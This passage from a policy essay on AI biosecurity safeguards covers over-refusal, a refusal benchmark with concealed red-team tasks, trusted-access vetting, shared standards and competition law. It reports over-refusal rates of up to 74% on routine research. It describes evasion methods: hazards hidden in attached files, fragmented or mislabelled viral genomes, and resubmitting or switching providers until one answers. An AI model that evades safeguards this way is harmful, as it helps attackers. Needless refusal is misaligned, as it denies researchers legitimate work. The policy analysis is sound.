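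Their answer changes when many lenders use the same rule. Anyone the rule misjudges then loses access to loans in general, and Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has no justification, while one that serves the lenders' aims has some, but profit may not be a good enough reason to shut someone out of a whole area of life. The seriousness of the wrong depends on how complete the exclusion is and how much it matters what the person is excluded from.

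A biosecurity classifier's refusals are easier to justify than a lender's, because preventing an attack benefits everyone, whereas a lender is protecting its profits. Providers can therefore justify refusing some honest researchers, even when every provider refuses the same ones. By Creel and Hellman's reasoning, though, that justification fails if the providers could have used a classifier that stops as many threats and refuses fewer researchers. Exclusion is also less harmful here than in hiring, because a virologist without a chatbot can still do virology, though the disadvantage will grow as competing laboratories come to rely on AI.

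The remedy Creel and Hellman propose would not work for AI biosecurity safeguards. They suggest that employers keep several classifiers of similar accuracy and pick one at random for each decision, so that no applicant fails everywhere. If an AI provider did the same, an attacker could resubmit a refused request until a classifier missed it. With four classifiers, one of which misses the request, ten attempts would have a 94% chance of getting it through.

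### BioSecBench-Refusal

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026) measured how AI agents from four companies respond to 107 realistic research tasks written by fourteen experts. The 61 routine tasks come from published research, and the 46 red-team tasks are fictional requests that conceal a hazard, usually in an attached file.

A filter that looks for alarming words would block one of the routine tasks, a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as in work on antivenoms. It would allow a red-team task that requests instructions for producing an unnamed protein, because only the attached sequence shows that the protein is a toxin.

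Wintermute and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They ran six of the models under two harnesses (the software through which an agent reads files and uses tools), which made 16 configurations. Each configuration attempted every task three times, for 5,136 runs, of which 4,627 gave a usable verdict.

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks, with Anthropic's Opus models the strictest on both. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than red-team ones. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91 across configurations, so those that refused more red-team tasks also tended to refuse more routine ones. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the safeguards mostly react to the wording of a request. Companies seem to differ more in how readily their safeguards refuse requests than in how well those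 safeguards identify dangerous ones.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because eight of the 16 configurations ran Claude models.

Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model began reasoning about the task. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. Wintermute and colleagues also asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused 14.5–19.6% of the red-team tasks, up from 13%. The gain is small, and the sample is also small because the filters still blocked many of the requests.

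Wintermute and colleagues caution that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that an ideal agent might refuse some of them. The tasks measure how strict a developer has chosen to be. A developer whose model refuses them is being stricter than the journals that published the methods, though a journal doesn't carry out the work for whoever asks. The tasks also use words such as "pathogen" heavily, so the 74% refusal rate overstates how often most biologists would be refused in a normal week. Several testers are themselves frustrated users. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, describing his daily experience of using AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration".

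One configuration's published refusal rate on the 61 routine tasks was only 7%, so at most about four of them can have been refused on every attempt by every configuration. A uniform safeguard as strict as the strictest configuration would have refused about 45. Researchers can therefore currently get around most refusals by switching systems. Attackers can do the same, because one configuration refused only 1% of the red-team tasks, which means at least one system would work on almost every concealed threat.

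### The same gap serves researchers and attackers

Toups and colleagues describe switching to another system as a kind of informal redress for someone whom the first has failed. For a biosecurity safeguard, this redress is the arbitrage gap. Giving the four providers from the earlier example a 10% chance each of missing a harmful request shows both sides:

| | Legitimate requests that all four refuse | Harmful requests that at least one answers |
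|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.16% | 34% |
| One shared classifier | 20% | 10% |

The objection is largely right for anonymous users. If anyone can use any of four providers, the four together work like a single lenient provider that rarely refuses researchers and often helps attackers. Someone who wants to keep safeguards different across providers to help researchers is partly arguing for more lenient safeguards, and should be ready to defend that directly.

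Attackers may gain more than legitimate researchers from differences between providers' safeguards, because a hospital laboratory may have permission to send its data to only one provider, while someone planning an attack can use any provider that answers.

A safeguard has to tell researchers from attackers to help one without helping the other, either by understanding the task better or by knowing who is asking. LatchBio's later test of xAI's Grok 4.6 on the same benchmark offers some evidence that the first is possible. Grok was the only model that both refused more than half of the red-team tasks and answered more than half of the routine ones. Nearly all its refusals came from the model itself rather than a filter. It recognised viral genomes that the testers had split into fragments and a virus they had deliberately mislabelled. It helped with tasks aimed at neutralising a toxin and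 refused those aimed at redesigning one.

Scoring above 50% on both counts is a modest standard. A model that refused at random half the time would score about 50% on each, so Grok beat chance but could still have missed nearly half the threats. LatchBio also reports that earlier versions of Grok 4.6 did significantly worse, so the result applies to one version and may not hold for later ones.

### Who qualifies for trusted access

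Trusted access takes the second route. In a variation on the first section's example of 100,000 legitimate requests and 100 harmful ones, the provider vets its users, and those it approves send 80,000 of the legitimate requests. The provider applies the lenient threshold of 0.9 to approved users and the strict one of 0.2 to everyone else.

| | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
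|---|---|---|
| One threshold (0.5) for everybody | 10 | 3,000 |
| Two thresholds, 2 harmful requests from vetted users | about 3 | 2,560 |
| Two thresholds, 20 harmful requests from vetted users | about 10 | 2,560 |

Good vetting reduces both the number of harmful requests allowed and the number of legitimate requests blocked. But if the vetting lets in a fifth of the harmful requests, almost all the security benefit disappears. In either case, the classifier blocks 12% of requests from legitimate users without approval, up from 3%.

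One of several OpenAI programmes, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, invites organisations to apply to use its main models for biology. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and the research must fit the organisation's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, diagnostics, genomics and supervised teaching. The terms also call for channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person to oversee the access. The organisation must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

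A separate model, GPT-Rosalind, is OpenAI's most capable for life-science research. Tarre reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) that at first, in April, only qualified customers in the United States could use it. By June, according to his *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, eligible organisations worldwide could apply, including those without an OpenAI Enterprise account. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate route for academic laboratories at American universities only. The company's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* presents a programme for vetted developers and government partners who work on defences against biological threats.

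Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, is newer and narrower. It gives vetted professionals access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards for their field. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations, though it planned to admit more in the US and abroad. Everyone else in the field has to use a less capable model. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, from late August, says that researchers in biology and chemistry "will still be limited to our Opus-class models" for now.

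These conditions favour established institutions, particularly American ones. The doctoral student with the vaccinated mice could not get OpenAI's biology access by herself, because someone with authority would have to apply on her university's behalf. An independent researcher has no institution to apply through. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims, but that programme is also only for select institutions that have service agreements with the company.

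An affiliation is also imperfect evidence of good intentions, as the supposedly civilian chikungunya project showed. Even simple facts can be hard to check. Anthropic withdrew Fable worldwide in June, instead of barring only foreign nationals, because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*.

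### A shared vetting list and the need for appeals

Providers could also vet users together. SecureBio has proposed something similar, a single national system of managed access. A researcher would fill in one application instead of four, small providers could rely on checks they can't afford themselves, and an impostor caught by one company could not simply apply to the next.

The list harms the honest applicants it wrongly denies. If four providers each wrongly reject 5% of honest applicants and their errors are independent, one honest applicant in 160,000 is rejected by all four. If the providers share one decision with the same error rate, it is one in 20. In practice, separate providers' errors would overlap, since they would all be wary of the same unfamiliar institute or missing document, but a second provider would at least look at the case afresh. A denial also affects everything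 a researcher asks for until someone reverses it, whereas a classifier's mistake blocks one request, which she can reword.

As a compromise, providers could share approvals but not denials. Any provider could accept another's approval, and an applicant rejected by one could still try the rest. This would protect honest applicants well, but a malicious applicant would only have to get past the most careless provider. If each of four providers independently approved 1% of malicious applicants by mistake, 3.9% of those who applied to all four would get at least one approval, which would give them access everywhere.

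An appeal is a better second opinion than another chatbot because the reviewer can look at more evidence, whereas the other chatbot may only be more lenient. A supervisor can confirm that a student exists, and a biosafety committee can confirm that it approved her project. If a shared list wrongly excludes 5% of honest applicants and appeals correct four-fifths of those errors, 1% remain shut out. A malicious applicant can appeal too, but has to produce documents and answer questions under a name the reviewer can check, which is much harder than typing the same request into another chatbot.

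But a second reviewer may repeat the first one's mistake. Toups and colleagues compared AI models with dermatologists on images of skin lesions and found that the dermatologists' outcomes were more homogeneous than the models'. So an appeal to a colleague who reads the same file may correct few mistakes. An appeal needs a reviewer who did not make the first decision and can ask for new information.

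Applicants also need to know why they were refused so that they can contest mistakes. Creel and Hellman give the example of a lender that rejects a woman because of a bankruptcy she never had. She can correct the error only if the lender tells her the reason. A vetting body could tell an applicant that it failed to confirm an affiliation, or that it matched them to a suspended account, without revealing how it detects suspicious prompts.

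Current programmes promise much less than this. OpenAI's biology terms let the company suspend or end access "in its sole discretion" and describe no appeal. Its *Request access* form for GPT-Rosalind says only that organisations OpenAI cannot admit now may be eligible later. Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives research credits, not exemptions from safeguards, but it also screens applicants for biosecurity concerns. The programme's rules make Anthropic's decisions "final and binding", and a help page says the company cannot reply individually to rejected applicants.

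While providers vet researchers separately, someone whom OpenAI rejects can still apply to Anthropic if her employer is eligible. A shared list would remove that option, so its operator should offer appeals from the first day. One advantage of a shared list is that a successful appeal would restore access to every provider at once, whereas under separate programmes the researcher would have to persuade each company.

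## Where negotiated standards settle and how slowly they change

Before providers can share a vetting list, a taxonomy or a minimum refusal rate, somebody has to define it. If they negotiate it, the developer that wants the rule least may be able to hold out until the others accept a weak one. Changing the rule later then takes another negotiation. Political scientists have studied both problems for decades, mostly in treaties on fishing, pollution and trade.

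### The law of the least ambitious program

In a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic, the political scientist Arild Underdal argued that when an agreement needs everybody's consent, it will contain only "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, examine when this "law" holds. It needs roughly four conditions:

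- Every party that the rule covers has to agree to it.
- Each party cares only about its own gains and losses.
- Nobody pays a reluctant party to accept the rule, or offers it a concession on some other matter.
- If the talks fail, each party goes back to deciding for itself, and nobody penalises it for staying out.

In a hypothetical example, five AI developers have biological safeguards scored from 0 to 100 for strictness. Each developer has a level it would choose alone, but would accept a somewhat higher one if its rivals had to meet it too, because it would then lose fewer customers to them.

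| Developer | Level it would choose alone | Highest joint level it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 25 | 45 |
| C | 40 | 60 |
| D | 55 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 90 |

All five can accept 20, and A would veto anything higher, so a unanimous agreement can't go above 20. Four of the five developers already do more than that. What the agreement does to them depends on whether 20 is only a floor or also a ceiling:

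| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 | 25 | 40 | 55 | 80 | 42 |
| Floor of 20 | 20 | 25 | 40 | 55 | 80 | 44 |
| Everyone at exactly 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A floor of 20 raises A and doesn't change the other four. If 20 is also the maximum, the other four fall to 20 and average strictness drops by more than half.

Someone who can switch providers freely cares only about the laxest one, which goes from 10 to 20 in both cases. So by the arbitrage argument, even the least ambitious agreement is worth something. But the ceiling adds no protection against this person and weakens protection against everyone who stays with B, C, D or E.

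Legislators sometimes write ceilings. According to Legal 500's *The FRESH Act Could Upend The Patchwork Of State PFAS Laws* (2026), a draft American food bill, the FRESH Act, would override any state rule "not identical to" the federal one, including stricter state limits on PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, in food packaging. A biosecurity rule could set a less obvious ceiling by limiting over-refusal to, say, 5% of legitimate requests. A provider with a mediocre classifier could then lower its refusal threshold only so far, however cautious it wanted to be. That restriction may well be justified by the protection it gives researchers, but the rule's drafters should know that they are setting a ceiling.

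A floor can also lead strict developers to lower their standards, even though it allows them to exceed it. E may exceed 20 partly because it fears lawsuits or public blame after an attack. Once an official minimum exists, E can reply that it did everything the rule required. How much this protects E depends on the law. In American product liability cases, complying with a safety regulation generally counts in a manufacturer's favour but doesn't settle the case. If a statute made compliance a complete defence, E would have much less reason to stay at 80.

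In the example, A's improvement adds 10 points to the total, so the average falls if the other four together relax by more than 10. E alone could cause that by going from 80 to 65. The laxest provider would still be at 20 instead of 10, so a person willing to switch providers would find it harder to get help than before, while a person who only used E would find it easier.

No minimum standard for refusals exists yet, so there is no direct evidence of AI developers loosening their safeguards to match one. GPT-5.5's falling score on BioTIER shows that safeguards can also become less strict without a common standard, and a minimum would at least limit how much they loosen.

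### How many join and how much they promise

B, C, D and E could also go ahead without A. The fewer developers take part, the higher the floor they can all accept:

| Who joins | Highest floor they all accept | Laxest of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 20 | 20 | 44 |
| B, C, D and E | 45 | 10 | 47 |
| C, D and E | 60 | 10 | 47 |
| D and E | 70 | 10 | 45 |

Leaving A out gives a higher average but leaves the laxest provider unchanged. This does little harm unless A's model is capable enough to help with a weapon, in which case the broad agreement at 20 does more to prevent switching than the narrow one at 60. The table also makes the narrow agreements look somewhat better than they would be, because B would accept 45 only if its rivals were subject to the same rule, and with A outside it would probably want less.

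The economist Scott Barrett predicted in 1994 that environmental treaties would be either "broad but shallow" or "deep but narrow". VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* claims that climate negotiations have since confirmed this prediction. Barrett later argued that, under a slightly weaker assumption about how rational countries are, they often do better with a modest treaty that everyone joins than with a demanding one that only some join.

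Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, give a reason to be suspicious of agreements that everybody keeps. Other researchers had found that states mostly obey treaties without any threat of punishment. In response, Downs and colleagues describe a school board member who attends concerts in her own district, where budget cuts have reduced rehearsals, and in a rival district without cuts. She counts about as many mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. Likewise, states may choose treaties they would have had little trouble keeping anyway.

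They therefore measure a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In the example, a floor of 20 has a depth of 10 for A and zero for everyone else. All five developers would probably comply perfectly, but an audit confirming this would give us almost no information about how much the floor had changed their behavior.

Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would each set tariffs of 100% without a treaty. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5% holds if each country responds to cheating by abandoning the treaty for two periods. Even if the punishment lasts forever, the countries can sustain a cut of at most about 37%. These figures come from invented preferences, but the pattern would apply to a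 provider that signs a strict standard and then quietly relaxes its filter to win customers.

The Mediterranean countries reached consensus on a plan against marine pollution by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution increased. Limits on oil discharges from tankers at sea also failed at first. From 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. Negotiators then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which inspectors can check in port, and compliance became almost perfect. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

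The tanker case is encouraging for AI safeguards because the ballast tank rule was better obeyed than the discharge limit, even though it was more expensive to follow. Someone could check compliance and impose a serious penalty for breaking the rule. An agreement that providers will "prevent misuse" resembles the discharge limit, while one that sets a refusal rate on a test an outsider can run at any time is closer to the ballast tank rule.

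Downs and colleagues suggest that regimes with many members tend to be shallow, and that a group might do better by admitting only states that will seldom want to cheat. But they write "We do not know" about whether wide membership actually makes a regime shallower. Barrett (1998) sees the difficulty as deterring countries from staying out while benefiting from what the members do. For AI providers, staying out is probably a harder problem than cheating, since regular testing can catch a member that cheats but does nothing about a company that never joined.

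### When the least enthusiastic party does not decide

Underdal later qualified his law, saying that a reluctant party has a veto only if the agreement cannot work without that party. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, came into force without the United States. Hovi and Sprinz add several limits.

Not every body decides by unanimity. In the cited data on environmental agreements, formal rules call for unanimity or consensus 47% of the time, although negotiators use them 79% of the time in practice. The European Community's rules on catalytic converters for small cars stalled while every government had a veto, and passed once a majority was enough. If any three of the five developers could bind the rest, the joint level could rise from 20 to 60. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning will also have to choose between unanimity and majority rule, though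 a private body can't stop a company from leaving.

Payments can also win over reluctant parties. When Britain resisted European limits on pollution from large power plants, the other governments compensated its allies until Britain stood alone and gave in. A strict AI developer could offer a laxer one free use of its classifier, which would lower the cost of compliance and might raise the level A can accept well above 20.

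Even the order of voting can matter. Suppose two developers are at 10 and each can veto any change. One wants to move to 60 and the other to 30, but both prefer either figure to staying at 10. If they vote on 60 first, the second developer can reject it, knowing that the first will then accept 30. If they vote on 30 first, the first developer can reject it, and the second will then accept the stricter 60 rather than stay at 10. This works only if neither developer can reopen the first vote or credibly commit to rejecting the second proposal.

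Formal equality can also hide large differences in power. *In the shadow of law or power* (2002), a study of the world trade system, calls the system's consensus rule "organized hypocrisy" because powerful states shape the agenda before the others are asked to agree. A developer with a small market share might therefore be unable to hold out against the largest companies or the American government. But if a powerful party wants a weak rule, its power makes the standard worse.

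The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is the best-known example of an agreement becoming much stricter. In 1987 its members agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by about the end of the century. By 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop producing them by 1996. Most of Underdal's conditions were missing. If members fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind all members. Rich countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones comply. Members also restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that stay out. The treaty's design probably isn't the only reason it became stricter, because chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which made each round of cuts easier to accept.

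Strict rules can also spread without a treaty. David Vogel, a political scientist, called this the "California effect" in his book *Trading Up* (1995). American law let California set tougher limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country and later let other states copy them. Carmakers did not want to lose the Californian market, so they built cleaner cars, and national limits then tightened too. Companies that have already paid to meet a strict rule also have a reason to want it applied to their competitors.

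This has begun to happen with AI laws. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers at DLA Piper saw the influence of laws from California, New York and Illinois in a draft federal bill. The effect should be strongest for duties such as publishing a safety plan, because a company that has written one for California can use it everywhere. It should be weaker for biology filters, because a provider can make them strict in one place and loose in another by changing a setting, whereas a carmaker saves money by building one model for all its markets.

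### The European code and the White House accord

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI went through three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version came out in July 2025. Independent experts chosen by the European Commission wrote it after consulting companies, governments and campaigners, so no company could veto the text. A company could refuse to sign, as Meta did, but it would then have to prove in another way that it met its duties under the EU's AI Act. Underdal's law would not predict a very weak text under these rules.

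Every version of the text required developers of the most capable models to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The drafters made concessions elsewhere. Large-scale discrimination was on the main list of risks in the first draft but had become optional by the third.

The code sets minimum requirements, which signatories may exceed, but they are mostly procedural. A developer must assess the risk, decide in advance how much is acceptable, and take measures to stay within that limit. The developer sets the limit itself, subject to scrutiny by the Commission. Developers A and E could therefore both follow the code conscientiously while one refused far more biology requests than the other.

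The White House accord of 29 September 2026 specifies even less. It is voluntary and names no common auditor or testing method. President Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: internal company controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies promise to monitor their models in areas including biosecurity.

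According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do. If A intends its filter to block only the crudest requests for help with a weapon, and the filter does so reliably, A passes the audit. The accord thus sets a minimum for how companies check their safeguards but not for the safeguards themselves, and it sets no maximum for either.

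The finished text cannot show whether bargaining weakened the accord, but by Downs and colleagues' measure it appears shallow. As Business Standard notes, AI developers already test their own models, try to break them and publish the results. For most of them, only the regular outside audit and the board committee are new. These could matter a good deal if the auditors later get a real standard to apply. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the accord's text allows that it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law. The companies would do the hard bargaining over levels in those meetings, and each would remain free to walk away.

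### Pre-emption of state laws in the United States

In the United States, the argument over floors and ceilings is mostly about pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. A pre-emptive ceiling limits what states can require, but companies can still do more. If Congress set a level of 20 and barred states from requiring more, E could voluntarily stay at 80, but California could not make A go to 40.

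Successive proposals have moved away from a ceiling:

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Blocks them for ten years | Ceiling |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, draft of June 2026 | Blocks laws on how companies develop models for three years | Ceiling, with federal duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Blocks new duties on developers in three areas | Ceiling in those areas |
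| FRONTIER Act, changes outlined in November 2026 | Overrides only weaker laws | Floor |

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI without setting a federal standard instead. The June 2026 draft, by contrast, included federal requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would have had to publish safety plans covering the risk of a model helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction. They would also have had to pay for an independent audit every six months, and penalties would have reached up to $1 million per violation per day.

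The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July, would pre-empt state law more narrowly, in the areas of risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, explains that the bill limits pre-emption to the functions that the Act itself would regulate. A state law that required a minimum refusal rate for dangerous biology might therefore survive, though a court could disagree.

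On 19 November Trahan's office published a summary of changes that would turn the clause into what it calls "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law that protects people better than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her office had not released the full text by the end of November.

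So redrafting has strengthened the position of the stricter states, the opposite of what a simple reading of Underdal's law would suggest. Hovi and Sprinz's account of a similar case in the European Union helps explain why. In 1996 and 1997 Britain and some other governments wanted to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice. They needed unanimous consent and could not get it, so the court kept its powers. Unanimity usually protects the least ambitious party, but in this case it protected the more ambitious arrangement because that arrangement already existed. American states can already regulate AI and will go on doing so if Congress does nothing, so those who want to stop them have to assemble a majority.

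The November elections made that harder by giving Democrats control of both houses from January. But Democrats can't pass a federal minimum alone. Their 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and the president, who would also have to sign the bill, wants a national standard that is "minimally burdensome". Any federal minimum that passes will have to be acceptable to some people who would prefer a weaker one. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, a state legislator and a privacy advocate both doubt that a comprehensive law will pass within a year, and an industry representative questions how comprehensive any law would be.

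Meanwhile, the federal government has put pressure on states without passing a statute. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on AI transparency. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May while facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that no court had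 yet ruled on those lawsuits. Such pressure can limit how strict state laws are even if it has little basis in law, because a state may not want to pay to fight it.

The argument for a single national rule is serious. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, told the panel in Keith's report that state requirements can contradict each other, as when laws make companies verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. Identity checks for biology researchers could create the same conflict. He also argued that differing rules burden small companies most. His group's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is less persuasive, because it depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

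A federal floor would only partly answer Schruers, because each state could still add its own stricter rules. Someone would also have to decide which rules are stricter. A state law might require providers to refuse more biology requests but make no provision for trusted access. That law would protect the public better in one respect and leave vaccine researchers worse off, and a court would struggle to say whether it was "more protective" than a federal law with the opposite balance.

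### Revising a rule that many parties share

A rule that was right when the parties agreed on it may be wrong a year later. Hovi and Sprinz discuss what the political scientist Fritz Scharpf called the "joint decision trap". If changing a rule takes unanimous consent, and the old rule continues when the parties can't agree, a single member that still prefers the old rule can keep it in force. Members may also have given up the power to act on their own, so they can't fix the problem separately either.

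The party that least wants a rule can block its adoption, and once the rule is in force, the party that most wants it can block its repeal. The treaty on trade in endangered species requires a two-thirds majority both to add a species to the list of those with a complete trade ban and to remove it. If 30 members voted, 11 could keep a species on the list indefinitely.

A shared taxonomy of dangerous biology with the same voting rule would have the same bias. Negotiators could struggle to add a new technique if the laxest developers objected. They could also struggle to remove a harmless one, since no cautious company or government would want to be the one that voted to relax a rule on bioweapons. Researchers who work on a topic listed by mistake might then face refusals for years.

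Governments' lists of dangerous pathogens can change slowly. American law requires officials to review the list of "select agents", the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins, at least every two years. If a new danger appears at a random point in a two-year cycle, the next review is a year away on average. If drafting and consultation take another six months, the average delay is 18 months. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in about four months, so a new capability could spread to freely downloadable models long before an AI taxonomy updated on that schedule included it.

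Lists also tend to name specific threats, so they miss new ones that don't have names yet. The DNA-screening tools that failed in Wittmann and colleagues' study had trouble with proteins that AI software had redesigned. A taxonomy organised by what a technique can do, such as helping a virus escape immunity, would go out of date more slowly than a list of organisms, but it would be vaguer, and developers would disagree more often about what it covers.

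Disagreements between taxonomies, like those between classifiers, can reveal mistakes. If one of five providers classed a new method of assembling viruses as routine and the other four restricted it, an evaluator could ask which classification was right, and any provider that was wrong could change its list the same day. If all five had copied a wrong entry from a common standard, a provider might hesitate to depart from it even after someone found the error, particularly if compliance gave it legal protection. A floor avoids part of this problem because each provider can add restrictions immediately, but it doesn't help a provider that wants to remove one.

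An expiry date is one way to force a review. Both the federal duties and the freeze on state laws in the June 2026 draft would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. With an expiry date, a rule's supporters need a majority to keep it, instead of its opponents needing one to end it, so a useful minimum could lapse because Congress was busy with something else. Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator behind the Utah bill, objects that even a temporary freeze is too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

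Quick revision also has risks, as the CrowdStrike update showed, so each change to a shared standard needs some testing first. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits for listed chemicals by a relatively quick procedure, but adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment that each country must ratify. A biosecurity standard could likewise let a technical panel revise individual entries and reserve larger changes for full negotiation.

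### What different rules can teach

Common rules also make it harder to find out which rules work. Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy", meaning that each can try something different and Congress can copy what succeeds. His own Utah bill would have shown whether a 15-day deadline produces useful incident reports, but it did not pass. He plans to bring it back.

Suppose five approaches to classifying biology requests all stop the same share of threats but wrongly refuse 2%, 5%, 8%, 12% and 20% of legitimate requests. Nobody knows in advance which is which. If the providers pick one at random and all adopt it, they can expect to refuse 9.4% of legitimate requests. If each tries a different one for a year, the average that year is also 9.4%, but afterwards they can all switch to the one that refuses 2%. On average, the trial adds no mistaken refusals, and it spares researchers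 most of them in every later year.

Differences between companies' safeguards have already allowed one such comparison by accident. LatchBio could see that Grok 4.6 distinguished concealed threats from routine research better than its rivals did only because xAI relied more on the model's own judgement and less on a separate filter. If every company had followed a standard that required the filter to make the decision, nobody could have made the comparison.

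The legal scholar Roberta Romano makes the fullest case for this kind of diversity in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014). She examines the Basel accords, in which regulators from the main financial centres agree on how much capital banks must hold against losses. Under the first accord, a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to an ordinary business but only $4 for every $100 in home mortgages. This gave banks all over the world the same reason to favour mortgages over business loans. If regulators misjudge a risk under such a system, the error applies everywhere and many banks get into trouble together.

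Romano doubts that regulators can know the best rule in advance, since finance changes quickly and banks adapt to whatever the rules reward. She would keep the Basel accords but let countries depart from them if a review by other regulators found no threat to the wider financial system. Regulators would continue to monitor each departure. They could then compare results and correct mistakes before every country had made them.

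Defenders of common bank rules reply that a country that experiments with lax rules may attract business while its neighbours bear part of the cost when its banks fail, which is why regulators wanted the accords. They add that countries that ask for exceptions may mostly want weaker rules. The accords also set minimums, so a country that thinks mortgages are riskier than the standard assumes can already require its banks to hold more capital, and some countries do require more than the minimum. It is also unclear how much harmonisation contributed to the 2008 crisis, since banks in different countries fared very differently under broadly similar rules.

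The first of these replies is even stronger for biological safeguards. A failed experiment at one provider could contribute to an outbreak that harms people who have never used its model, and correcting the safeguard later would not undo the harm. In the example of five approaches, the trial added no risk only because all five stopped the same share of threats. If one had stopped far fewer, attackers could have used that provider for the whole year.

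Experiments with over-refusal are much safer, because a bad result would mostly mean a year of frustrated researchers, who can go elsewhere in the meantime. Romano's review procedure would suit this case reasonably well. A provider that wanted to replace a required filter with its model's own judgement could first show, on a confidential set of concealed threats, that the new method catches at least as many as the filter does. The test might still miss something, so the reviewers would need to repeat it with new threats and be able to withdraw permission quickly.

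## Competition law and agreements between AI developers

Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, often prohibits rivals from agreeing on how strict to be, although the bargaining between developers A to E assumed that such agreements were legal. The law stops companies from making deals about the things they are supposed to compete on, and strictness is one of them. To a virologist, a provider that answers more questions sells a better product. If every provider agrees to answer fewer, she loses that choice, even if the agreement makes the world safer.

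### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", without considering the companies' reasons, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less. Courts judge most other agreements case by case under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

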